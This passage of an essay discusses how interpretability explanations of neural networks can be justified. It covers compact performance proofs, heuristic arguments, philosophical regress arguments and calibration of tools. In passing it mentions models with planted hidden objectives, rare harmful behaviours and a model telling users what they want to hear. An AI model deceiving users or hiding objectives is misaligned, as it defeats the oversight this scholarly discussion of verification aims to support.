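A trained network is a mathematical object, so someone could try to prove that it gives the right answer at least a certain share of the time. Such a proof would be about the network, since most of the answers people want from an AI can't be proved mathematically. No one can prove from axioms that a patient has pneumonia, for example.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, used explanations of networks to do this. Their theorems have the form

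average score over the chosen inputs ≥ b,

where the score is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so b is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. They trained 151 small networks to find the largest of four numbers, each between 0 and 63. For example, the right output for 5, 17, 41 and 30 is 41.

The brute-force proof runs a network on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible inputs and counts the right answers. This gives the network's exact accuracy, 99.92 per cent on average, but it takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and requires no understanding of the network. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no work. A useful explanation should let us prove a high accuracy with much less work than brute force.

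The researchers found that each network's one attention head gives larger numbers more weight, then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4. In the example, 41 gets nearly all the weight because the next largest number is 11 lower. The order of the numbers hardly matters. When the researchers removed the part of the attention calculation that depends on position, average accuracy was practically unchanged.

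This explanation greatly reduces the number of cases to check. One proof considers only sequences made from the largest number, the last number (where the network produces its answer) and at most one other. If the network is right on the sequences that combine 41 and 30 with 5, and on those that combine 41 and 30 with 17, the proof can also count 5, 17, 41 and 30 as right. There are fewer than 90,000 such combinations of numbers. A still shorter proof uses more of the explanation and checks fewer details:

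| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Use part of the explanation | about 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use all of the explanation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The middle proof needs about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The last proof is sixteen times shorter than the middle one, but its guarantee is much weaker. The networks are equally accurate in every row. The guarantee weakens because the explanation is only approximately true, and the shortest proof relies on it most.

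Gross and colleagues compared 102 ways of constructing such proofs. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and they found suggestive evidence that more faithful explanations gave tighter guarantees. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat compact proofs as a way to score any causal explanation of a network, since both accuracy and simplicity improve the score.

This test has an advantage over those that false explanations can pass, because a wrong explanation lengthens the proof or weakens its guarantee without making the guarantee false. A good score still doesn't show that the explanation is the only correct one, because two different explanations might lead to equally good proofs. Wilson Wu and colleagues used the method on the kind of network for which Chughtai's and Stander's teams had given inconsistent explanations. Neither earlier explanation led to a useful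 guarantee. A proof based on a more complete explanation guaranteed at least 95 per cent accuracy for 45 per cent of the networks Wu's team trained.

### When small errors add up

Wang and colleagues tested their circuit in GPT-2 by replacing everything outside it with average activations. A proof must instead allow for the worst effect the unexplained parts could have, because otherwise its guarantee might be false.

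If the input is 40, 40, 40 and 41, the number 41 gets only about 53 per cent of the weight, and the three 40s share the other 47. Copying a number raises its score by an average of about 22 points compared with other numbers, so 41 beats 40 by only about 1.5 points. The network also has a path that bypasses the attention head and changes the scores by around 2.5 points. In practice this path barely affects accuracy. But anyone writing a proof without checking the path's effect in each case has to assume that it favours 40, and so can't guarantee the right answer.

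The problem gets worse as errors from different parts of a network combine. In some of the short proofs, Gross and colleagues bounded part of the unexplained remainder only by its overall size, and the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003 per cent. The network is nearly always right, so this guarantee is true but useless. Gross and colleagues consider this kind of error a key obstacle and suggest settling for heuristic guarantees instead of strict ones.

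### Arguments weaker than proof

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has tried to develop arguments of this weaker kind. In 2022, Paul Christiano, Eric Neyman and Mark Xu proposed formal "heuristic arguments", which treat quantities as independent until someone points out a connection between them.

If a network has 100 small errors, each of which raises or lowers a score by 1, a proof that uses no other information about them must allow for a total error of 100. When the errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, the total will typically be about √100, or 10. The smaller figure is usually a better estimate, but it isn't guaranteed, because the errors might all have the same cause.

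Heuristic arguments might also help with failures too rare to appear in tests. Suppose a model does something harmful only when two units are active together, and each is active on one input in a thousand. A proof based on those rates alone can't rule out harm on one input in a thousand, since the units might always be active together. A heuristic argument would give an estimate of one in a million, on the assumption that the units are independent. If someone then showed that both units respond to the same phrase, the estimate would have to rise. Such evidence can defeat a heuristic estimate but not a valid proof. A heuristic argument therefore justifies a belief only for someone who has reason to think that no important connection is missing.

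In 2025, the center adopted the more specific goal of estimating a network's average output from its weights at least as accurately as running it on random inputs would, given the same computing time. Even very small networks have turned out to be difficult. In 2026, it released a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights as a challenge to other researchers. The largest one its researchers thought they more or less fully understood had 32 weights, and they had failed to fully understand one with 432.

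### Properties nobody knows how to state

A large language model has billions of weights and far too many possible inputs to check by brute force. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of just ten tokens. Gross and colleagues could run the brute-force proof on inputs of at most four numbers, and their networks had only one layer. Nobody has shown that explanations of large models can be accurate enough to produce useful guarantees.

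Even with more computing power, a proof would still need a formal specification. Unlike "the largest of four numbers", "pneumonia" has no exact definition that could be applied to pixels. Researchers could prove that a model gives the right label for 10,000 X-rays that doctors have already diagnosed, but that would be an ordinary test. To guarantee its accuracy on future patients, they would also have to specify which X-rays will occur and how often. Gross and colleagues assumed that every sequence of numbers was equally likely, which is reasonable for a toy task but not for hospital X-rays.

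The difficulty is greatest for claims such as "the model reasons honestly". One could define honesty as giving the answer that a probe finds in a certain layer, and perhaps prove that a model nearly always does so. But the probe might be detecting what the user wants to hear, in which case the theorem would be true of a model that tells users what they want to hear. The Yang–Mills committee could compare a formal statement with definitions that physicists and mathematicians already accepted. A committee judging a theorem about honesty could not do this, because there is no accepted definition of honest reasoning in terms of weights and activations.

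## Does the demand for reasons to trust an explanation ever end?

Someone who uses a probe to measure a model's honesty needs a reason to think that the probe detects honesty. An experiment might supply one, but a sceptic can then ask why the experiment deserves trust. The doctor with the X-ray faces the same demand, and the sceptic's case against her has seven steps:

1. The doctor needs a reason to rely on the model's output, and she offers the explanation that the output depended on the lung.
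2. The explanation needs a reason too, such as a test that it passed, and so does every further reason she gives.
3. Her reasons must therefore go on for ever, come back to one she has already given, or stop at a belief that nothing justifies.
4. An endless series of reasons justifies nothing.
5. A circle of reasons justifies nothing.
6. A series that stops at a belief that nothing justifies doesn't justify anything either.
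7. So the doctor isn't justified in relying on the output.

Philosophers call the three outcomes in step 3 Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient Greek sceptic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sceptics of Agrippa's school used it to make people suspend judgement, which they hoped would bring calm. Nothing in the argument is peculiar to AI. It would equally forbid the doctor to believe that the X-ray machine was plugged in, so it gives her no special reason to distrust the explanation. Most philosophers treat it as a puzzle about which step is false, and the main theories of justification give different answers:

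| Theory | Step it rejects | Where the reasons for an explanation could rest |
|---|---|---|
| Foundationalism | 2 | Results that anyone can see by re-running an intervention |
| Reliabilism | 2 | A method that usually gives true explanations |
| Infinitism | 4 | Further tests that researchers could always supply |
| Coherentism | 5 | Agreement among many methods and results |
| Wittgenstein's "hinges" | 6 | Assumptions that every test takes for granted |

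In practice, people often stop giving reasons for trusting an explanation sooner than any of these theories would allow. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) examines how the inventors of well-known explanation methods justified them. One method, layer-wise relevance propagation, divides the score for an output among the parts of the input. Most of the experiments in the original paper demonstrated how good the resulting pictures looked, which shows only that the explanations are plausible.

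### What anyone can re-run

Step 2 depends on the assumption that "only beliefs based on reasons can justify other beliefs" (Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science). Foundationalists deny this, and usually say that experience can justify a belief directly. Someone who sees a tomato in good light is justified in believing that it's there, without first proving that their eyes are reliable. Similarly, a researcher who sets an activation to zero can directly see the label change from "pneumonia" to "healthy".

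Traditional foundationalists would let her start only from the belief that the screen seems to read "healthy", since she can hardly be wrong about that. Moderate foundationalists would let her start from the belief that it does read "healthy", and accept a small risk of error. Interpretability researchers need the moderate version, because how a screen seemed to one of them is no use to another.

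These starting points are unusually good because anyone with the weights can run the same input through the same network and change the same activation, which no neuroscientist can do with a brain. People outside the company that owns a closed model can't do this, so their series of reasons ends with what the company tells them.

But a belief about what happened on the screen does not by itself justify an explanation. A patch along the diagonal of the dog-recognising network did change its output, but the conclusion that the network recognised dogs that way was false. The strictest foundationalists accept only what logically follows from their starting points. Geiger and colleagues came close to that standard with their hand-built network because they tried every combination of inputs. Nobody can try every input to a language model, so researchers have to infer the explanation from a sample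 of results, and several explanations may fit that sample. Foundationalism therefore ends the series of reasons for "this change has this effect", but not for "this unit stands for fluid in the lung".

Infinitists, such as the philosopher Peter Klein, reply that a series of reasons need not end. Nobody has to hold infinitely many beliefs, as long as a further reason is available whenever somebody asks for one. This describes good research fairly well, since someone can always test the circuit on new names or in a new training run. It's less convincing as an account of justification. If one unjustified reason supports nothing, it's hard to see how a longer series of them could support anything. When a researcher has run five tests, her justification comes from those five, not from a sixth she could run.

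Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in *On Certainty* that reasons end in things people neither justify nor doubt, which later philosophers call hinges. An interpretability researcher takes it for granted that the computer adds correctly and that the file she opened is the one she saved. Mattioli and colleagues cite Wittgenstein for the related point that a tool needs no justification as long as its use is justified. But people may treat something as a hinge only because nobody has questioned it. One of Wittgenstein's examples was that no one had been to the Moon. Users of saliency maps could likewise take it for granted that a map depended on what the network had learned, until researchers tested the maps on networks with random weights. Researchers have little excuse for treating an assumption as a hinge if an easy experiment could test it.

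### When methods agree

Coherentists hold that a belief is justified by its place in a whole system of beliefs that support and explain one another, so reasons don't have to form a line in which each supports the next. Critics reply that a system can be coherent without matching the world. If a swimmer and someone reading a book exchanged all their beliefs, both sets would be as coherent as before, but the person reading would believe he was swimming. Similarly, a set of feature names, circuit diagrams and written descriptions could fit together but describe a different network than the one being explained.

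Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, treat consistency as central but don't claim that it is enough. They point out that researchers usually have no correct explanation to compare a new one with, so consistency is generally the only thing that can make it more trustworthy. They ask that different methods with the same goal explain the same output in the same way. The methods should also explain different outputs differently, because two programs that always coloured the centre of the film would agree about every patient.

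Before methods are compared with each other, each has to be consistent on its own, giving similar explanations for similar cases and different ones for different cases. Popular methods fail both to be consistent and to agree with each other. Adding the same amount to every input value can make several kinds of saliency map wrong, even though the network's prediction stays the same. In some studies, LIME rarely agreed with SHAP, which divides the credit for an output among the input's features.

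Agreement between methods can be strong evidence when they work in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* endorses the philosopher Ian Hacking's argument that it would be a preposterous coincidence if two completely different physical systems produced the same pattern of dots by mistake. The argument depends on the two systems having different sources of error.

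Suppose two methods each report whether an output depended on the lung or on the mark, and each is wrong 20 per cent of the time. If their errors are independent, both are wrong in 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent, of cases. If one flaw causes all the errors of both, they are both wrong in 20 per cent. In between, a common flaw might mislead both methods in 10 per cent of cases, while their other errors are independent:

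| Errors | Both wrong | Methods agree | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 4% | 68% | 94% |
| Half from a common flaw | 11% | 82% | 86% |
| All from a common flaw | 20% | 100% | 80% |

When all the errors have one cause, the second method adds nothing. When half do, adding methods with the same flaw soon makes their agreement less reliable. If ten of them gave the same answer, it would be right only about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a single method. When the flaw had no effect, the ten methods would make independent mistakes and fail to agree completely about 70 per cent of the time, so complete agreement is a sign that the flaw may have affected them all.

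Independence is hard to achieve in interpretability. LIME and SHAP both alter the input and observe the output, and an NLA's verbalizer and reconstructor both begin as copies of the model they describe. Schuster and Boge accept that consistency doesn't guarantee truth. They suggest testing how well consistency predicts correctness on benchmarks where the correct explanation is known, which would add evidence that doesn't itself rest on consistency.

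The philosopher Susan Haack combined foundationalism with coherentism and compared evidence to a crossword. An entry has to fit both its clue, which corresponds to experience, and the entries that cross it. In interpretability, the results of interventions would be the clues, and the accounts from different methods would be the crossing entries. Her view seems closer to how researchers justify an explanation than either theory alone.

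### A fuel gauge that checks itself

For a reliabilist, the series of reasons can stop at a method that usually gives true explanations, even if no one can show that it does. If the doctor's coloured map came from such a method, she would be justified in believing it even if she had never heard of the tests. This ends the regress, but it doesn't help a hospital choose between two methods. The doctors who use the faithful one are justified, but no one at the hospital can tell which method that is. Computational reliabilism requires evidence that a method is reliable, which is more useful but starts the series again.

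Worthless evidence of this kind is also easy to produce. In 2000, the philosopher Jonathan Vogel described Roxanne, who trusts her car's fuel gauge without any evidence that it works. When the gauge reads "full", she believes that the tank is full, and because she can also see the reading, she concludes that the gauge was right that time. She repeats this for months, never checking the tank in any other way, and infers from the gauge's perfect record that it is reliable.

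Philosophers call this bootstrapping, and nearly all of them agree that Roxanne has learned nothing about the gauge. A broken gauge would have produced the same perfect record, so the record is no evidence either way. Yet if the gauge is reliable, a simple reliabilist has to say that each of her beliefs about the tank was justified, and it's hard to identify which later step went wrong. Vogel took this as an objection to reliabilism. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the problem affects any theory on which people can gain knowledge from a source before they know that it is reliable. Those theories include many kinds of foundationalism.

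Roxanne's argument is an example of what William Alston called epistemic circularity. She has no reason to believe its premises unless she can rely on the gauge, even though its conclusion isn't one of those premises. Alston thought that our arguments for trusting our senses have the same fault, because we check what we see by looking again, or by touching and listening. He held that such an argument can still justify its conclusion for someone whose senses are in fact reliable. But he saw that a believer in a crystal ball could defend it in the same way, so such arguments can't help anyone decide which sources to trust.

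According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen later proposed a way to justify trusting the senses. If it is rational to infer from something's looking red that it is red, a person can apply this rule to an imagined case and conclude, without looking at anything, that if something looks red, it is red. Even if this reply works for eyesight, it would be absurd for a newly built tool such as a verbalizer, because nobody can work out by reasoning alone that the tool is accurate.

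Researchers sometimes test verbalizers in subtly circular ways, though none would simply believe a description that says an activation is about Korean history and then count it as correct. Denamganaï, for example, took a verbalizer's own descriptions as the standard of truth. A language model that grades descriptions might also share the verbalizer's misconceptions and mark them correct. Roxanne's procedure could never have counted against her gauge, but some tests that use only the tool are still informative because the tool could fail them. If a verbalizer gave contradictory descriptions of the same activation, for example, at least one of them would have to be wrong.

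### Good detectors and right results

Roxanne could settle the matter by putting a measuring stick in the tank. Scientists looking for something new may have no comparable check. The sociologist Harry Collins called this difficulty the experimenters' regress. A good detector gives the right result, but people know the right result only from good detectors. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, explains that, for Collins, an agreement "essentially external to experimental procedures" breaks the circle.

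*Epistemology of Experimental Physics* (Boyd, 2021) recounts a dispute of this kind from the 1660s. Christiaan Huygens put a tube of water inside a glass vessel and pumped out the air around it. Ordinary water fell in the tube, but water from which he had removed the dissolved air stayed up. Huygens came to regard this as a sign of a good pump, but Robert Boyle thought it meant the pump was bad, because air left in the vessel could be holding the water up. Even after Robert Hooke produced the effect in London in 1663, Boyle objected that they had no gauge to show how much air remained.

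Michael Nauenberg repeated the experiment with a modern pump for a 2015 article. The water without dissolved air did fall, but only at a much lower pressure than ordinary water. He estimated that the old pumps left more than 15 per cent of normal air pressure, enough to support about a metre and a half of water. Boyle's suspicion was therefore reasonable. His remedy, a pressure gauge, was reasonable too, because it would have let people test the pump without first deciding what the water should do.

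Collins's main example is the physicist Joseph Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves. Allan Franklin, a historian and philosopher of physics, replies that physicists could calibrate the detectors by sending pulses of acoustic energy into the antennas as a substitute signal. The six experiments run by Weber's critics picked up the pulses with high efficiency, but Weber's missed them. Weber worried that the critics' method of searching the data would overlook real waves, so they also searched their data with his method and still found none.

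Collins answers that a substitute is useful only if it affects the instrument as the real thing would. Hardly anyone would doubt that known voltages do this when used to calibrate a voltmeter, but no one had a known gravitational wave with which to calibrate a detector. Franklin comments in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics* that the gravitational-wave case is not at all typical of physics. In a 2016 joint publication, Collins accepted that tests like Franklin's are necessary, but not that they are sufficient in deep disputes.

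Interpretability researchers are in a position closer to Weber's than to that of someone calibrating a voltmeter, because nobody has a set of activations whose meaning is already known. They can instead test their tools on networks with a mechanism that researchers built in, models with a planted objective, or known patterns that researchers add to a model's activations. Adding a known pattern is the most like using an acoustic pulse, because it tests the tool on the same model that researchers want to understand.

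If a tool fails such a test, as Weber's detector did, that is a good reason to distrust it. Passing is weaker evidence that the tool can be trusted, because a planted objective may leave different traces from one that arose in ordinary training. Researchers can make the test more informative by planting objectives in several very different ways. If a tool found them equally often regardless of how they were planted, we could more reasonably expect it to find natural ones. The autoencoder that revealed a planted objective only when its own training data described that objective would fail this stricter test.

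Calibration need not end at a perfect standard. Between 1889 and 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of one metal cylinder in Paris. The cylinder could gain mass from dirt in the air and lose it when somebody cleaned it, yet by definition its mass was always exactly one kilogram. Metrologists, who study measurement, noticed that its mass was changing relative to other cylinders and suspected that the standard itself was drifting. The philosopher Eran Tal concludes that calibration is a search for agreement among carefully modelled measurements, none of which has special authority. Boyd puts more weight on records of how each measurement was made, because scientists can use them to correct old results when an assumption turns out to be wrong. On Boyd's account, the regress stops in practice at assumptions that scientists adopt tentatively.

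### Is there a last evaluator?

In *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) argues that checking AI systems leads to a regress with "no privileged end point". Mahran's premise is that no judge can respond to a difference it doesn't perceive. For example, a judge might grade solutions to maths problems by reading only the answer, a single digit. The reasoning behind each answer is either valid or flawed, so there are twenty kinds of solution, but the judge can distinguish only ten. It has to give a valid and a flawed solution with the same answer the same grade, and nothing it perceives could reveal the mistake. Only an evaluator that can tell the two apart could reveal it, but that evaluator has blind spots of its own.

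This argument is sound when applied to the belief that an evaluator has missed nothing, so it threatens any claim that a model lacks some ability or hidden objective. It weakens positive findings much less. If a probe gives different readings for two inputs, the model's activations for those inputs must differ, and establishing that doesn't require a sharper evaluator. Mahran makes the same point. The difference in activations might still play no part in what the model does.

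Each evaluator also doesn't have to draw finer distinctions than the last. A second judge that notices only whether the reasoning is valid would be useless for grading answers, but the two judges together can distinguish all twenty kinds of solution. Mahran proves that adding an observer helps exactly when it can separate two things that the existing observers together can't, so a thousand copies of the first judge would be no better than one. Mahran's results also concern only which distinctions a model can draw, and checking whether a model's conclusion is true may take far less ability than reaching it. For example, a small program can check a Lean proof that it couldn't have discovered.

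A different argument comes from Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin (2025), in *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable*. They treat explaining as a search. A biologist who wants to explain protein folding to a computer scientist has to find an idea they both know, such as optimisation, and build on it. If the explainer has N concepts, of which K are shared, and tries them one at a time in no particular order, the average number of tries is

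N / (K + 1).

With 300 concepts and 9 in common, this comes to 30 tries. With 29 in common, it is only 10.

Neither of them knows K, so each failure is a reason to think that it's small. If they start by considering every possible value of K equally likely, the chance that the next concept works after k failures is 1 / (k + 2). If success is worth ten times the effort of one try, they can expect no net gain from continuing after eight failures. There is still a 97 per cent chance that they share a concept that would have worked. Two honest people who communicate perfectly can therefore be right to stop looking for an explanation even when one exists.

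Truong and colleagues infer that people may always have to trust some AI outputs without an explanation. Their model shows that it can be rational to stop asking, but it doesn't follow that it is rational to believe, because the computer scientist could suspend judgement instead. Truong and colleagues also recommend that AI systems earn people's trust through track records and independent verification, which are reasons too. They have therefore shown only that one kind of reason can run out. Their model also concerns a single conversation. A hospital can ask a specialist to spend a month on an explanation that no doctor could follow during a consultation, and then rely on the specialist's findings.

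### When passing the question on is progress

Each time someone supports an explanation with a test, part of the trust moves from the explanation to the test. This deferral would be pointless if a check had to be beyond doubt before it could help, but it doesn't. Suppose an explanation is 80 per cent likely to be true. A working test passes 95 per cent of true explanations and 5 per cent of false ones, while a broken test passes everything. The value of a pass depends on how likely the test is to be broken:

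| Chance that the test is broken | Chance that an explanation that passes is true |
|---|---|
| 100% | 80% |
| 10% | 96.3% |
| 1% | 98.5% |
| 0.1% | 98.7% |
| 0% | 98.7% |

Even a test with a one in ten chance of being broken removes most of the doubt about an explanation. Checking the test, so that this chance falls to one in a hundred, raises confidence by another two percentage points. A further round of checking adds about a fifth of a point. The sceptic can keep asking for reasons, but each answer adds less confidence than the last. She can also ask for a reason to believe the percentages, which the calculation cannot provide. It is meant for people who already accept rough estimates of how often tests fail, as they do for thermometers and blood tests.

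The doubt shrinks only if each check is more trustworthy than whatever it checks. A check can be more trustworthy because it is simpler, which is why it is progress to rely on a small proof checker instead of an AI's mathematical argument. It can also be independent of what it checks. The researchers who investigated Claude's replies in Russian could read the faulty training examples without trusting the descriptions that led to them. A check can also be easier than the original task, as multiplying factors together is easier than finding them.

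Using one language model to explain another often has none of these advantages. The explaining model is about as complicated as the model it describes, and may not be independent of it. A larger, more capable model might be a better judge, but people would understand it even less. Trust in it would then depend on its record of correct answers, which people can establish only for questions they can answer some other way.

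Deferring to an easier check can also fail because the check may measure the wrong thing. The squared distance between two activations is quick to calculate, and anyone can repeat the calculation, but an NLA trained on falsehoods scored almost as well by that measure as a normal one. The score had little to do with whether the descriptions were true.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot is honest. The developer trains a second model to describe the chatbot's activations, uses a third to grade the descriptions, and gives the safety team a one-page summary of the grades. The summary is far easier to read than the activations, but the team is hardly closer to knowing whether the chatbot is honest. They would learn more by intervening on the activations to test a single description.
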